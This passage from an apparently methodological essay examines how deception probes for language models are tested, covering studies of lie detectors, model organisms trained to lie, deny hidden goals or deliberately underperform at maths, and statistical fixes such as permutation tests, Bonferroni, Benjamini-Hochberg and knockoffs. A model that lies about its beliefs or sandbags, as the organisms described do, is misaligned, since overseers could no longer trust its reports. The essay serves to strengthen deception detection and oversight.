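| Ally trials (the model should tell the truth) | 0.075 | 0.184 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Rival trials (the model should lie) | 0.075 | 0.187 | 0.331 | 0.361 |

On ally trials, the activations moved by nearly a quarter of their norm at the last layer, although every version of the instruction called for the truth. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 alternative versions moved the activations further on rival trials, so the effect of the instruction depended on whether it applied. But at layer 32, the distance on ally trials, where no lie was called for, was still two thirds of the distance on rival trials. The versions also ranged in length from 159 to 392 characters, so wording may not account for all of the movement.

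The truthful–neutral comparison partly controls for wording. Turning the truthful prompt into the neutral one removes seven words, while turning it into the deceptive one changes only three, apart from "an" becoming "a". The deceptive prompt still shifted the average activations more, so the number of changed words alone doesn't explain the shift.

However, the truthful and neutral prompts set the same task and led to almost the same accuracy, so their activations would probably be close whether or not the model represents deception. The comparison also can't separate the effect of deception from the effects of the deceptive prompt's wording or the extra step of reversing an answer. A better control would ask for wrong answers without deception, for example in a game where everyone knows that "True" means "False". Another would call the model dishonest but ask for correct answers. Such controls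 are worth running because, in the spatial puzzle described earlier, an internal direction reversed without any lying.

As Jayabahu points out, the prompt fully determines the activations before the answer begins, so they are the same whether the model then lies or tells the truth. Comparing obedient and disobedient answers to the same prompt therefore wouldn't help at this position.

### Why a probe can separate any labels

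Researchers often present a probe's accuracy as evidence that two conditions differ. Accuracy on the training examples is very weak evidence of this when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples.

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. With $d$ coordinates, the probe has $d+1$ adjustable numbers. Requiring a total of +1 on every "honest" example and −1 on every "deceptive" one gives one equation per example. If there are at most $d+1$ examples and none is redundant, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. For example, a straight line on a page can split three points into two groups in any way, provided the points don't all lie on one line.

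Perfect separation remains likely well beyond that point, because the probe's outputs need only have the correct signs. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for a probe without the constant, the chance of separating $n$ randomly labelled examples equals the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. Long and colleagues trained their probes on 5,000 examples, and Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates. Getting fewer than 4,096 heads in 4,999 tosses is practically certain, so a probe could have fitted even random labels perfectly.

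Long and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on statements from topics the probe hadn't seen. Their probes predicted whether the model would answer "True" or "False". In Llama, the better of two methods reached a peak accuracy of 80% to 86% on held-out statements, depending on the instruction. Random labels would give about 50%.

If each instruction has only one wording, a probe trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions could score perfectly on held-out statements by detecting that wording. Jayabahu demonstrated this by inserting replies that never mentioned the secret bit, so none of them was a lie. A probe still identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when the test and training data shared games and wordings. The AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95 with new games and new wordings.

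### Deception detectors on new cases

Studies from 2026 tested probes on more varied lies, and several found large drops in performance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, each from a pair of honest and deceptive prompts. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. The standard pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

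The average rose to 0.721 when Natarajan and colleagues chose one prompt pair using separate validation examples, and to 0.797 when they chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing its test results. They call the second figure a ceiling and suggest matching probes to particular kinds of deception. Part of the gain to 0.797 probably comes from picking, among many probes, ones that scored well by chance.

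*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, applied existing deception probes to harmless text. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, reciting an actor's line or translating a deceptive sentence.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested both prompted lies and lies that came from training in *Did you lie?*, a June study from the UK's AI Security Institute. The prompted test used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, with separate wordings for tuning the detectors. They then trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a behaviour so that researchers can study it. One assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The organisms' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they told the user.

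| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on contrasting instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. It requires a cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen lie still had a 75% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen honest answer, so a badly placed cut-off explains part of the probe's fall to 0.52. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected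 examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

That first probe also performed near chance when they gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a prompt, so training wasn't the only cause of its failure. The 13 organisms represent only seven behaviours in two closely related models, so it is hard to generalise from the exact figures. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

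They also found an error in a 2025 study, which had reported that the same kind of probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the study's released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all responses. Setting the cut-off from whole-response scores reduced the detection rate on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

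In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai studied whether a probe trained on some kinds of lie detects others. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other sets of lies. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a standard probe's AUROC was 0.84 on a game of persuasion but 0.13 when models denied having dangerous knowledge. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.93. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features did no better than ordinary activations.

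Moustafa and colleagues interpret the score of 0.13 as a sign that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. It could also mean that the probe learned something else, such as a willingness to give information, whose relationship to lying is reversed in the new dataset. They didn't run significance tests, so the smaller differences between types of lie may be due to chance.

The most encouraging results came in October from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). For *Telling FIBS*, they collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, balanced between truth and falsehood and controlled for length, and trained probes on 152,980 of them. They tested the probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from the AI Security Institute, by comparing denials of a goal the model had with denials of goals it didn't. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models,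 about 0.82 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperformed at maths.

This is strong evidence that varied training data helps probes generalise, though the test was probably easier than real use. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could detect in the model's reasoning and the honest denials that the monitor didn't flag. A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. It used the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had answered truthfully.

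They suggest that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked out of context. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's bad behaviour, which fits that explanation. But the example also puts evidence of the lie in the text, and the probes had trained mostly on lies with such evidence.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' margins of error are more reliable in some tests than in others. In one test, a hint led the model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, and they calculated the margins by resampling whole questions (197 to 601 per model). This is the right unit because answers to the same question resemble each other. In another test, they collected many answers to 90 politically sensitive questions and resampled individual answers. Those margins are probably too narrow, because a hundred false answers could come from only a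 few questions.

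## A network with random weights, tested at every layer

Researchers who compare two behavioural conditions usually do so at every layer of a model, and each extra layer makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance. Brain researchers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a brain scan consists of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and a standard analysis tests each one separately.

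Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, demonstrated the danger by scanning a dead salmon with MRI. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it what emotion each person was feeling, and tested whether the signal in each voxel changed while a photograph was displayed. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

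At that threshold, about 8 of the 8,064 voxels would pass by chance. Finding sixteen is less surprising than it looks, because Bennett and colleagues had smoothed the images, a routine step that makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. False positives then come in clumps, and their number varies a lot from scan to scan. Because of this clumping, ignoring groups of fewer than three adjacent voxels didn't remove the false positives. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

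In the journal article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies made such a correction. In the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant studies (74%) did. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 did.

### A random network and 300 film reviews

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar experiment on a copy of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing from text. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and computed principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative.

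Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. With 300 sentences, any correlation stronger than about 0.11 has a p-value below 0.05, although it explains only about 1% of the variation. If an analyst tested ten components in each of BERT's 12 layers, about 6 of the 120 correlations would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on. It probably succeeded because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, and some words are more common in positive reviews. Multiple testing is a poor explanation for this result.

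### The chance of at least one false finding

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests an analyst makes. (The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported, is a looser standard.) *Why the maximum statistic* (2017) gives the formula for independent tests. If each of $V$ tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that none of them gives one is $0.95^V$, so the family-wise error rate is

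$$1 - 0.95^V$$

For a model with 32 layers, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.194$, or 81%. An analyst who tests every layer and reports those with $p < 0.05$ will therefore usually find a "significant" layer even if the two conditions don't differ at all.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 32 layers must reach $p < 0.0016$. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

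Layers are far from independent. In the residual stream, the activation at layer 17 is the activation at layer 16 plus an update. The analyst also uses the same prompts at every layer. If the honest prompts happen to include more questions about sport, that imbalance will probably appear in an early layer and persist through many later ones.

The table shows how this affects the error rates when there is no real difference between conditions at any of 32 layers. The rates apply when the statistics are normally distributed, the tests count only large values as evidence, and every pair of layers has the same correlation.

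| Correlation between layers | False-finding rate, no correction | False-finding rate, Bonferroni | Threshold per layer that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4.9% | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.1% | 0.0028 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.8% | 0.013 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.05 |

Correlation makes uncorrected testing less likely to produce at least one false positive, and it makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. At a correlation of 0.9, an analyst could use a threshold of 0.013, about eight times as lenient as Bonferroni's, and still keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. The stricter threshold misses more real differences, which is also Bennett and colleagues' complaint about Bonferroni in brain imaging.

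In a real model, neighbouring layers are generally more alike than distant ones, and the analyst doesn't know the correlations in advance. The analyst therefore has to estimate the right threshold from the data.

### Comparing each layer with the largest chance value

A family-wise error happens exactly when the largest of the chance values passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, explains. An analyst who knows how large that maximum tends to be can choose a threshold that it passes only 5% of the time. The permutation test described earlier can supply this information, and brain researchers have used it this way since the 1990s, according to *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002).

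To compare routing between honest and deceptive prompts in a 32-layer model, the analyst would:

1. Compute the JSD at every layer with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels of whole prompts once, and use that same shuffled set to recompute the JSD at all 32 layers.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 999. Each layer now has 1,000 values, including the real one.
4. Standardise each layer's values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
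5. For each of the 1,000 labellings, keep only the largest of the 32 standardised values.
6. For each layer, find the share of these 1,000 maxima that are at least as large as the layer's real standardised value. This is its corrected p-value.

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlations between layers. If a shuffle happens to put most of the sport questions in one group, the layers that respond to sport will all have high values, as they would in the real comparison. Shuffling separately at each layer would destroy these correlations and give a threshold about as strict as Bonferroni's.

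Standardising is necessary because the chance JSD differs between layers. In the earlier examples with 200 tokens per condition, the chance JSD was about 0.195 for the even layer (standard deviation 0.02) and about 0.07 for the uneven layer. Suppose the uneven layer's standard deviation is 0.01, and the real values are 0.205 for the even layer and 0.12 for the uneven layer.

The even layer's JSD is half a standard deviation above its baseline, which is unremarkable, while the uneven layer's is five standard deviations above. But if the analyst kept only the largest raw JSD from each shuffle, that maximum would almost always come from the even layer and be about 0.195. The uneven layer's JSD of 0.12 is below that, so the test would miss the only real evidence of a difference.

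*Permutation inference for the general linear model* states the general requirement that the statistic have the same chance distribution at every location. Standardising equalises the mean and the spread but not the shape, so layers with occasional extreme chance values still have somewhat more influence on the maximum. The analyst could instead convert each layer's values to p-values and keep the smallest from each shuffle, but the paper warns that this can considerably reduce power, because a limited number of shuffles gives only a limited number of distinct p-values.

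The corrected threshold remains valid when the conditions differ at some layers. If they differ only at layer 16, the largest value among the other 31 layers cannot exceed the largest among all 32, so the chance that any of those 31 passes the threshold is still at most 5%. Statisticians call this strong control, and it lets the analyst name the individual layers that passed.

### Runs of adjacent layers

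A modest difference that continues over many layers may not be large enough at any one of them to pass the corrected threshold. Cluster-based tests look for such runs. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, describes how they work for recordings of brain activity over time. Applied to layers, the procedure would be:

1. Choose an uncorrected threshold for each layer, such as $p < 0.05$.
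2. Group adjacent layers that pass it into runs, and add up the standardised values in each run.
3. Do the same after every shuffle, and keep the largest sum.
4. Compare each real run with the distribution of those largest sums.

Suppose layers 10 to 14 have standardised values of 1.8, 2.1, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.9. If the corrected threshold for a single layer is 2.8, none of them passes. But their sum is 10.1, and if the largest run's sum exceeds 8 in only 5% of shuffles, the run is significant as a whole.

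The cluster test differs from a rule such as "at least three neighbouring layers must pass", which resembles the rule that failed in the salmon study. Adjacent layers are correlated, so runs of passing layers also occur by chance. The cluster test accounts for this by measuring how long and how high such runs get in the shuffled data.

The method needs an order in which neighbours tend to behave alike. Layers are ordered this way, but the experts within a layer aren't. Expert 5 is no more similar to expert 6 than to expert 60, so a run of consecutive experts has no meaning.

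A significant run doesn't establish where a difference begins. The whole run has a single p-value, and the test's null hypothesis is that the labels make no difference at any layer, so rejecting it means only that there is a difference somewhere. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* therefore advises researchers to report a significant difference between conditions A and B, rather than a significant cluster at a particular place or time.

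Either edge of a run can be misplaced. The run can appear to start too early if chance pushes a layer with no real difference over the threshold, or too late if a real difference is still too small to cross it.

Rousselet measured these errors in 10,000 simulated experiments. Each compared 50 trials of noise with 50 trials of noise plus a signal that began at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250.

| Method | Typical error in the start | Estimates that were too early |
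|---|---|---|
| Cluster test | 34 ms late | 0.3% |
| Maximum-statistic test | 44 ms late | 1.5% |
| Change-point detection | 24 ms late | 5.6% |

The cluster test usually missed more than a third of the signal's rise. If a difference between honest and deceptive prompts grew steadily over nine layers, a proportional error would put its start about three layers too late. Tripling the number of trials reduced the cluster test's typical error only to 18 ms. In an earlier simulation by Sassenhagen and Draschkow, which used noise from a real brain recording, the estimated start was too early more than 20% of the time, so an analyst can't assume that the estimate is late.

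Even the maximum-statistic test, which gives every layer its own p-value, doesn't test where an effect starts. If layer 10 is significant and layer 9 is not, there may still be a difference at layer 9 that the test lacked the power to detect. The result also doesn't show that the difference is larger at layer 10, because the analyst hasn't compared the two layers.

Change-point detection addresses the question more directly by looking for where the mean and variance of the whole sequence change. But Rousselet's version assumed that an effect existed, and the simulated recordings had 251 time points, while Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers. Analysts can at least estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts many times, finding where the effect starts in each resample, and reporting the range.

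Published claims about language models often depend on the layer where a difference begins. Long and colleagues described a sharp divergence between layers 10 and 16, and Yang and colleagues described two directions that diverged from about layer 9. The differences are large, but the starting layers are best understood as approximate descriptions of how the differences change across layers.

### Choosing the best layer

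Many studies report only the layer where a probe or distance measure performed best. If researchers choose that layer and test it on the same data, then in a 32-layer model they have in effect run 32 tests and reported only the best one.

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 50% at every layer, and an analyst tests it on 200 balanced statements. The measured accuracy at each layer has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent layers will average about 57%, and an ordinary test at that layer would give a p-value of about 0.02. If the correlation between layers were 0.9, the best would average about 52%.

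Choosing the best layer also exaggerates real effects, just as picking the SAE features with the largest gaps does. Bennett and colleagues call this the non-independence error and distinguish it from the problem of multiple tests. Correcting the p-value for multiple tests doesn't fix the exaggerated estimate of the effect's size.

The simplest solution is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. The analyst can then choose the layer fairly freely, because chance advantages in the first set don't carry over to the second. The two sets must be independent, as with the split-half distance. If there are too few prompts to split, the maximum-statistic test still gives a valid p-value, because it selects the best layer again after every shuffle.

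Long and colleagues' peak probe accuracies of 80% to 86% are probably a little too high, because they come from the best layer and the better of two methods. But choosing the best results this way usually adds a few percentage points, so it can't explain why the probes did so much better than guessing.

### Shuffled labels and random weights

All the permutation tests so far keep the activations and shuffle the labels, to test whether the activations carry information about the label. Méloux and colleagues propose a different baseline, which keeps the text and labels but replaces the trained network with networks of the same design with random weights. This tests whether the information comes from training.

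The analyst calculates the p-value as in a label shuffle, but with random networks instead of shuffled labels. The statistic can be a probe's accuracy or any other measure of how well an explanation fits. For each random network, the analyst must repeat the whole procedure, including training a new probe.

In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and fitted a probe at every layer of the trained BERT. The probes all did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random networks. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers.

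That result doesn't show that training was useless for sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer fails the test if even one random network scores at least as high. The revised version of the paper uses 100 networks, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099. Neither 20 nor 100 networks is enough for a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers, which would require at least 239. A maximum-statistic test could use the same random networks for all the layers and wouldn't need such a small p-value.

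The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. The trained BERT did best in its middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. Even those layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

In the third task, a probe on the small model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, Méloux and colleagues randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone contained some geographical information, and random layers made that information harder for a linear probe to read. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

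The untrained router in the bilingual routing study served as a similar baseline, alongside a shuffle of the labels.

### Why a random network can pass an ordinary test

A random BERT assigns one arbitrary vector to "excellent" and another to "awful", and uses the same vectors every time. Later layers mix these vectors in arbitrary ways but don't erase them, so the average over a sentence still depends on its words. A probe can learn which averages go with positive reviews, so it is misleading to call its success on a random network a statistical error.

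The salmon's active voxels disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons, and a second scan would probably have produced different ones. A probe on the same random BERT would still predict sentiment in new reviews, and would generally do better if trained on more of them. A test that shuffles the labels would correctly give a small p-value, because the activations do contain information about sentiment.

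Méloux and colleagues accept that the salmon case differs, describing it as a simple oversight that a correction for multiple tests can fix, while the problems with studying neural networks are more fundamental. They are concerned about what researchers conclude from a probe, because much of the information it finds may already be in the token embeddings, and the network may never use it. They also call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar", since an explanation could pass it and still be wrong.

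A claim that a model has learned to represent deception needs evidence that the trained model's activations predict lying better than those of a random network. This comparison matters little for building a lie detector, which needs activations that predict lying in new situations, whether the information comes from training or from the wording of the text.

A copy of Llama with random weights would be an informative baseline for Long and colleagues' comparison. The words that differ between their prompts would still affect the activation at the last token, so wording alone would put the two conditions some distance apart at every layer, and a probe could probably tell them apart. Activations in random and trained networks can differ greatly in size, so the analyst would have to divide each distance by the typical length of an activation before comparing distances across the two networks.

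Even if a trained model separates the conditions better than a random network, the improvement could still come from a confound. A trained model represents topic, tone and sentence structure better than a random one, so it could also be better at separating two conditions that differ only in those respects. If the random network does just as well, though, the analyst has good reason to suspect that the words themselves are enough to separate the conditions.

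The choice of random baseline also affects what the comparison can show. Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained copy of the model, and rotating the activations at one layer by a random amount. None of these requires retraining the model when the method is applied to an existing one. However, a rotation changes neither the straight-line distance between two averages nor their cosine similarity, and a linear probe's weights can be rotated to match. A random rotation would therefore be a useless baseline for those measures, though it could help to test claims about individual coordinates.

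Research on image networks gives another reason for caution. Some methods highlight the important parts of an image, and researchers often check them by randomising a network's top layers to see whether the highlighting changes. If it doesn't, critics conclude that the method ignores what the network learned. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes this because some statistics of the activations change only slightly when the top layers are random, so even faithful highlighting should stay partly the same. In a language model, the residual stream carries the original token vectors past each layer, so randomising only the later layers would probably change the activations even less.

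### SAE features from random transformers

Méloux and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on randomly weighted transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The autoencoders still produced features that appeared interpretable. This matters for studies that treat such features as evidence of what a model has learned.

A participant in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the finding, read replies from several interpretability researchers and concluded that the results were valid but partly explained by the automatic labelling procedure. In such a procedure, a language model typically reads the passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of it. Features that respond to a single word are easy to describe, and a random network could yield many of them because it keeps words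 distinct.

Researchers who think they have found a learned feature for deception could train a second SAE on a copy of the same model with random weights and label its features in the same way. If that SAE also had a feature labelled "deception", they could check whether it responded only to words like "lie" and "dishonest". It would be more useful to compare the two features on passages that describe or contain deception without using those words, because a feature that only recognises vocabulary should do much worse there.

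## Thousands of features tested against one label

Testing every SAE feature produces far more false findings than testing every layer, because a model has a few dozen layers, but an SAE for one layer can have tens of thousands of features. Suppose an analyst tests 32,768 features for a difference between honest and deceptive prompts, and none of them is related to deception. With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 1,638 will still pass. A few of those will probably have descriptions that mention lying or secrecy, and the analyst could easily report them in a paper.

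A Bonferroni correction would prevent most false positives by requiring p < 0.0000015 for each feature, but it would also miss many real differences. It is meant for cases where even one false positive is unacceptable. An analyst who wants a list of features to study further can usually accept some errors, as long as most of the list is right.

### Limiting the share of false findings

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of reported findings that are false. If an analyst reports $R$ features and $V$ of them are false discoveries, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of $V/R$ over many repetitions of the study, with $V/R$ counted as zero when $R = 0$.

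Testing each feature at p < 0.05 does not hold the FDR to 5%. Suppose 100 of the 32,768 features truly differ and all of them pass the threshold. About 1,633 of the others also pass by chance, so about 94% of the findings are false.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works as follows:

1. Choose $q$, the highest acceptable FDR.
2. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the $i$-th p-value with the limit $iq/m$.
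4. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and report that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

Here are ten invented p-values with $q = 0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
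| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | no | no |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the analyst reports the first five features. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its limit. The analyst would have reported six features without correction and only two with the Bonferroni correction.

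The limits come from a simple estimate. With a threshold of 0.025 for all ten features, at most $10 \times 0.025 = 0.25$ unrelated features would pass on average, which is 5% of the five reported. This isn't quite a proof, because the analyst chose the threshold after seeing the p-values, but Benjamini and Hochberg prove that the procedure works when the tests are independent.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their false discovery rate procedure to a trial that had compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Three differences were significant under the Bonferroni correction. The new procedure found those three and a fourth, lower mortality.

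### Features that rise and fall together

SAE features aren't independent, because many of them respond to the same words and topics. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under certain kinds of positive dependence. One example is one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, provided that no feature unrelated to the label has a statistic negatively correlated with any other feature's. This condition is hard to meet with 32,768 features, because some may be substitutes for each other, so that one tends to be inactive when the other is active.

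Their second result covers any kind of dependence. The analyst runs the same procedure but first divides $q$ by

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$$

For ten tests this sum is 2.93, which lowers the first two limits to 0.0017 and 0.0034. Only the first feature in the table passes, so the result is stricter than Bonferroni's. Bonferroni also controls the FDR under any dependence. For 32,768 features the sum is about 11, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli version is more lenient than Bonferroni only if at least 11 features pass it.

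Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) write in *Panning for Gold* that, in practice, the original procedure usually keeps the FDR below its target even when the tests are dependent. They are more worried about how much the share of false findings can vary from study to study. For example, if the honest prompts happen to include more questions about sport, a hundred features that respond to sport could all pass. Most studies would have no such accident, so the average share of false findings could stay below 5% even though one unlucky study reported mostly false findings.

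### The smallest p-value a study can produce

Small studies have a different problem because their p-values can't get small enough to survive correction. Ten prompts per condition, as in the Mixtral example, can be labelled in 184,756 ways, so the smallest possible permutation p-value is about 0.000005, or twice that if the analyst didn't predict the direction of the difference. Bonferroni over 32,768 features requires 0.0000015, so no feature can pass, even one that separates the two conditions perfectly. The study's design therefore guarantees the result "no feature survived correction", which provides no evidence about the model.

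An analyst who draws shuffles at random also needs at least 655,359 of them to reach 0.0000015.

Benjamini-Hochberg is less affected because its p-value limits rise with rank. With $q = 0.05$ and ten prompts per condition, four features that all reached the minimum p-value of 0.000005 would pass together. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.001, and it would take 656 features at that value to pass together.

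Twelve prompts per condition are enough for a feature to pass the Bonferroni threshold without a predicted direction, but only if it separates the conditions almost perfectly. Sparse features need many more prompts. If a feature fires on six of the ten deceptive prompts and none of the honest ones, its p-value is the chance that all six would land in the deceptive group, which is 0.005. In a large study, each additional prompt the feature fires on roughly halves this chance. A feature that fires only under deception must therefore fire on about 20 prompts to pass, however many prompts the analyst collects.

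Testing fewer features often helps. The analyst can drop features that fire on too few prompts to possibly pass. This doesn't bias the test, provided the analyst counts firings over all prompts without looking at the labels. With 2,000 features left, the Bonferroni threshold is a p-value of 0.000025, which a test with ten prompts per condition can reach.

The maximum-statistic test described earlier also avoids the limit, because it doesn't require a separate p-value for each feature. But with 20 prompts and 32,768 independent, normally distributed features, the strongest correlation with the label arising by chance would typically be about 0.8.

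Formulas such as the t-test can give much smaller p-values from the same 20 prompts, but only by assuming a shape for the extreme tail of the distribution, and 20 prompts are too few to confirm that shape. Such assumptions can be badly wrong. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 500 observations of 200 variables, and the standard p-value for a variable with no effect fell below 0.001 about 2% of the time, roughly twenty times as often as it should.

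### Decoy features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a method that needs no p-values. The study used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and an SAE with 32,768 features at one of the model's layers. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review texts and asked which help predict whether a review is positive or negative.

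The method, called knockoffs, gives every feature a decoy. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced it for linear regression, and Candès and colleagues extended it to any relation between features and labels. The analyst generates the decoys without looking at the labels, so the decoys contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. If a decoy still looks useful for predicting the label, the analyst knows that features can look useful by chance.

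A decoy has to keep the original feature's correlations with the other features, which a shuffled copy doesn't do. Suppose one feature responds to "film" and has no bearing on sentiment, but often fires alongside another that responds to "masterpiece". Shuffling the "film" feature would break that link, so the copy would look less related to sentiment than the original. Formally, swapping any set of features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the features and decoys unchanged.

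Enkhbayar trained a logistic regression on all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. Each feature then gets a score,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its decoy's. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its decoy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ is therefore a fair estimate of how many useless features score above $t$. The analyst picks the smallest $t$ for which

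$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

and reports every feature that scores at least $t$. Here is an invented example with $q = 0.1$:

| $t$ | Scores of $t$ or more | Scores of $-t$ or less | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 0 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 1 | 2/18 = 0.111 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 2 | 3/31 = 0.097 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 5 | 6/40 = 0.150 |

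The analyst would choose 0.6 and report 31 features. Because of the extra 1, a list at $q = 0.1$ must contain either no features or at least ten, so the method can't be used to find one deception feature on its own.

With the same $q$, Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or less, since a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just above 0.1. If the decoys are sound, an imbalance of 129 to 11 is strong evidence that many of these features are related to sentiment.

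### Features missing from the list

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations". This doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold for several other reasons.

A feature that knockoffs do not select may be redundant. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond what the other features provide. If two features both fire on "awful" and always have the same strength, neither adds anything to the other, so neither passes the test, even if together they are the best evidence of a negative review. Sparse autoencoders often have several features with similar meanings. An analyst who wants to know which features differ between two conditions should test each one separately, as with Benjamini-Hochberg, and accept that some will differ only because they are correlated with others.

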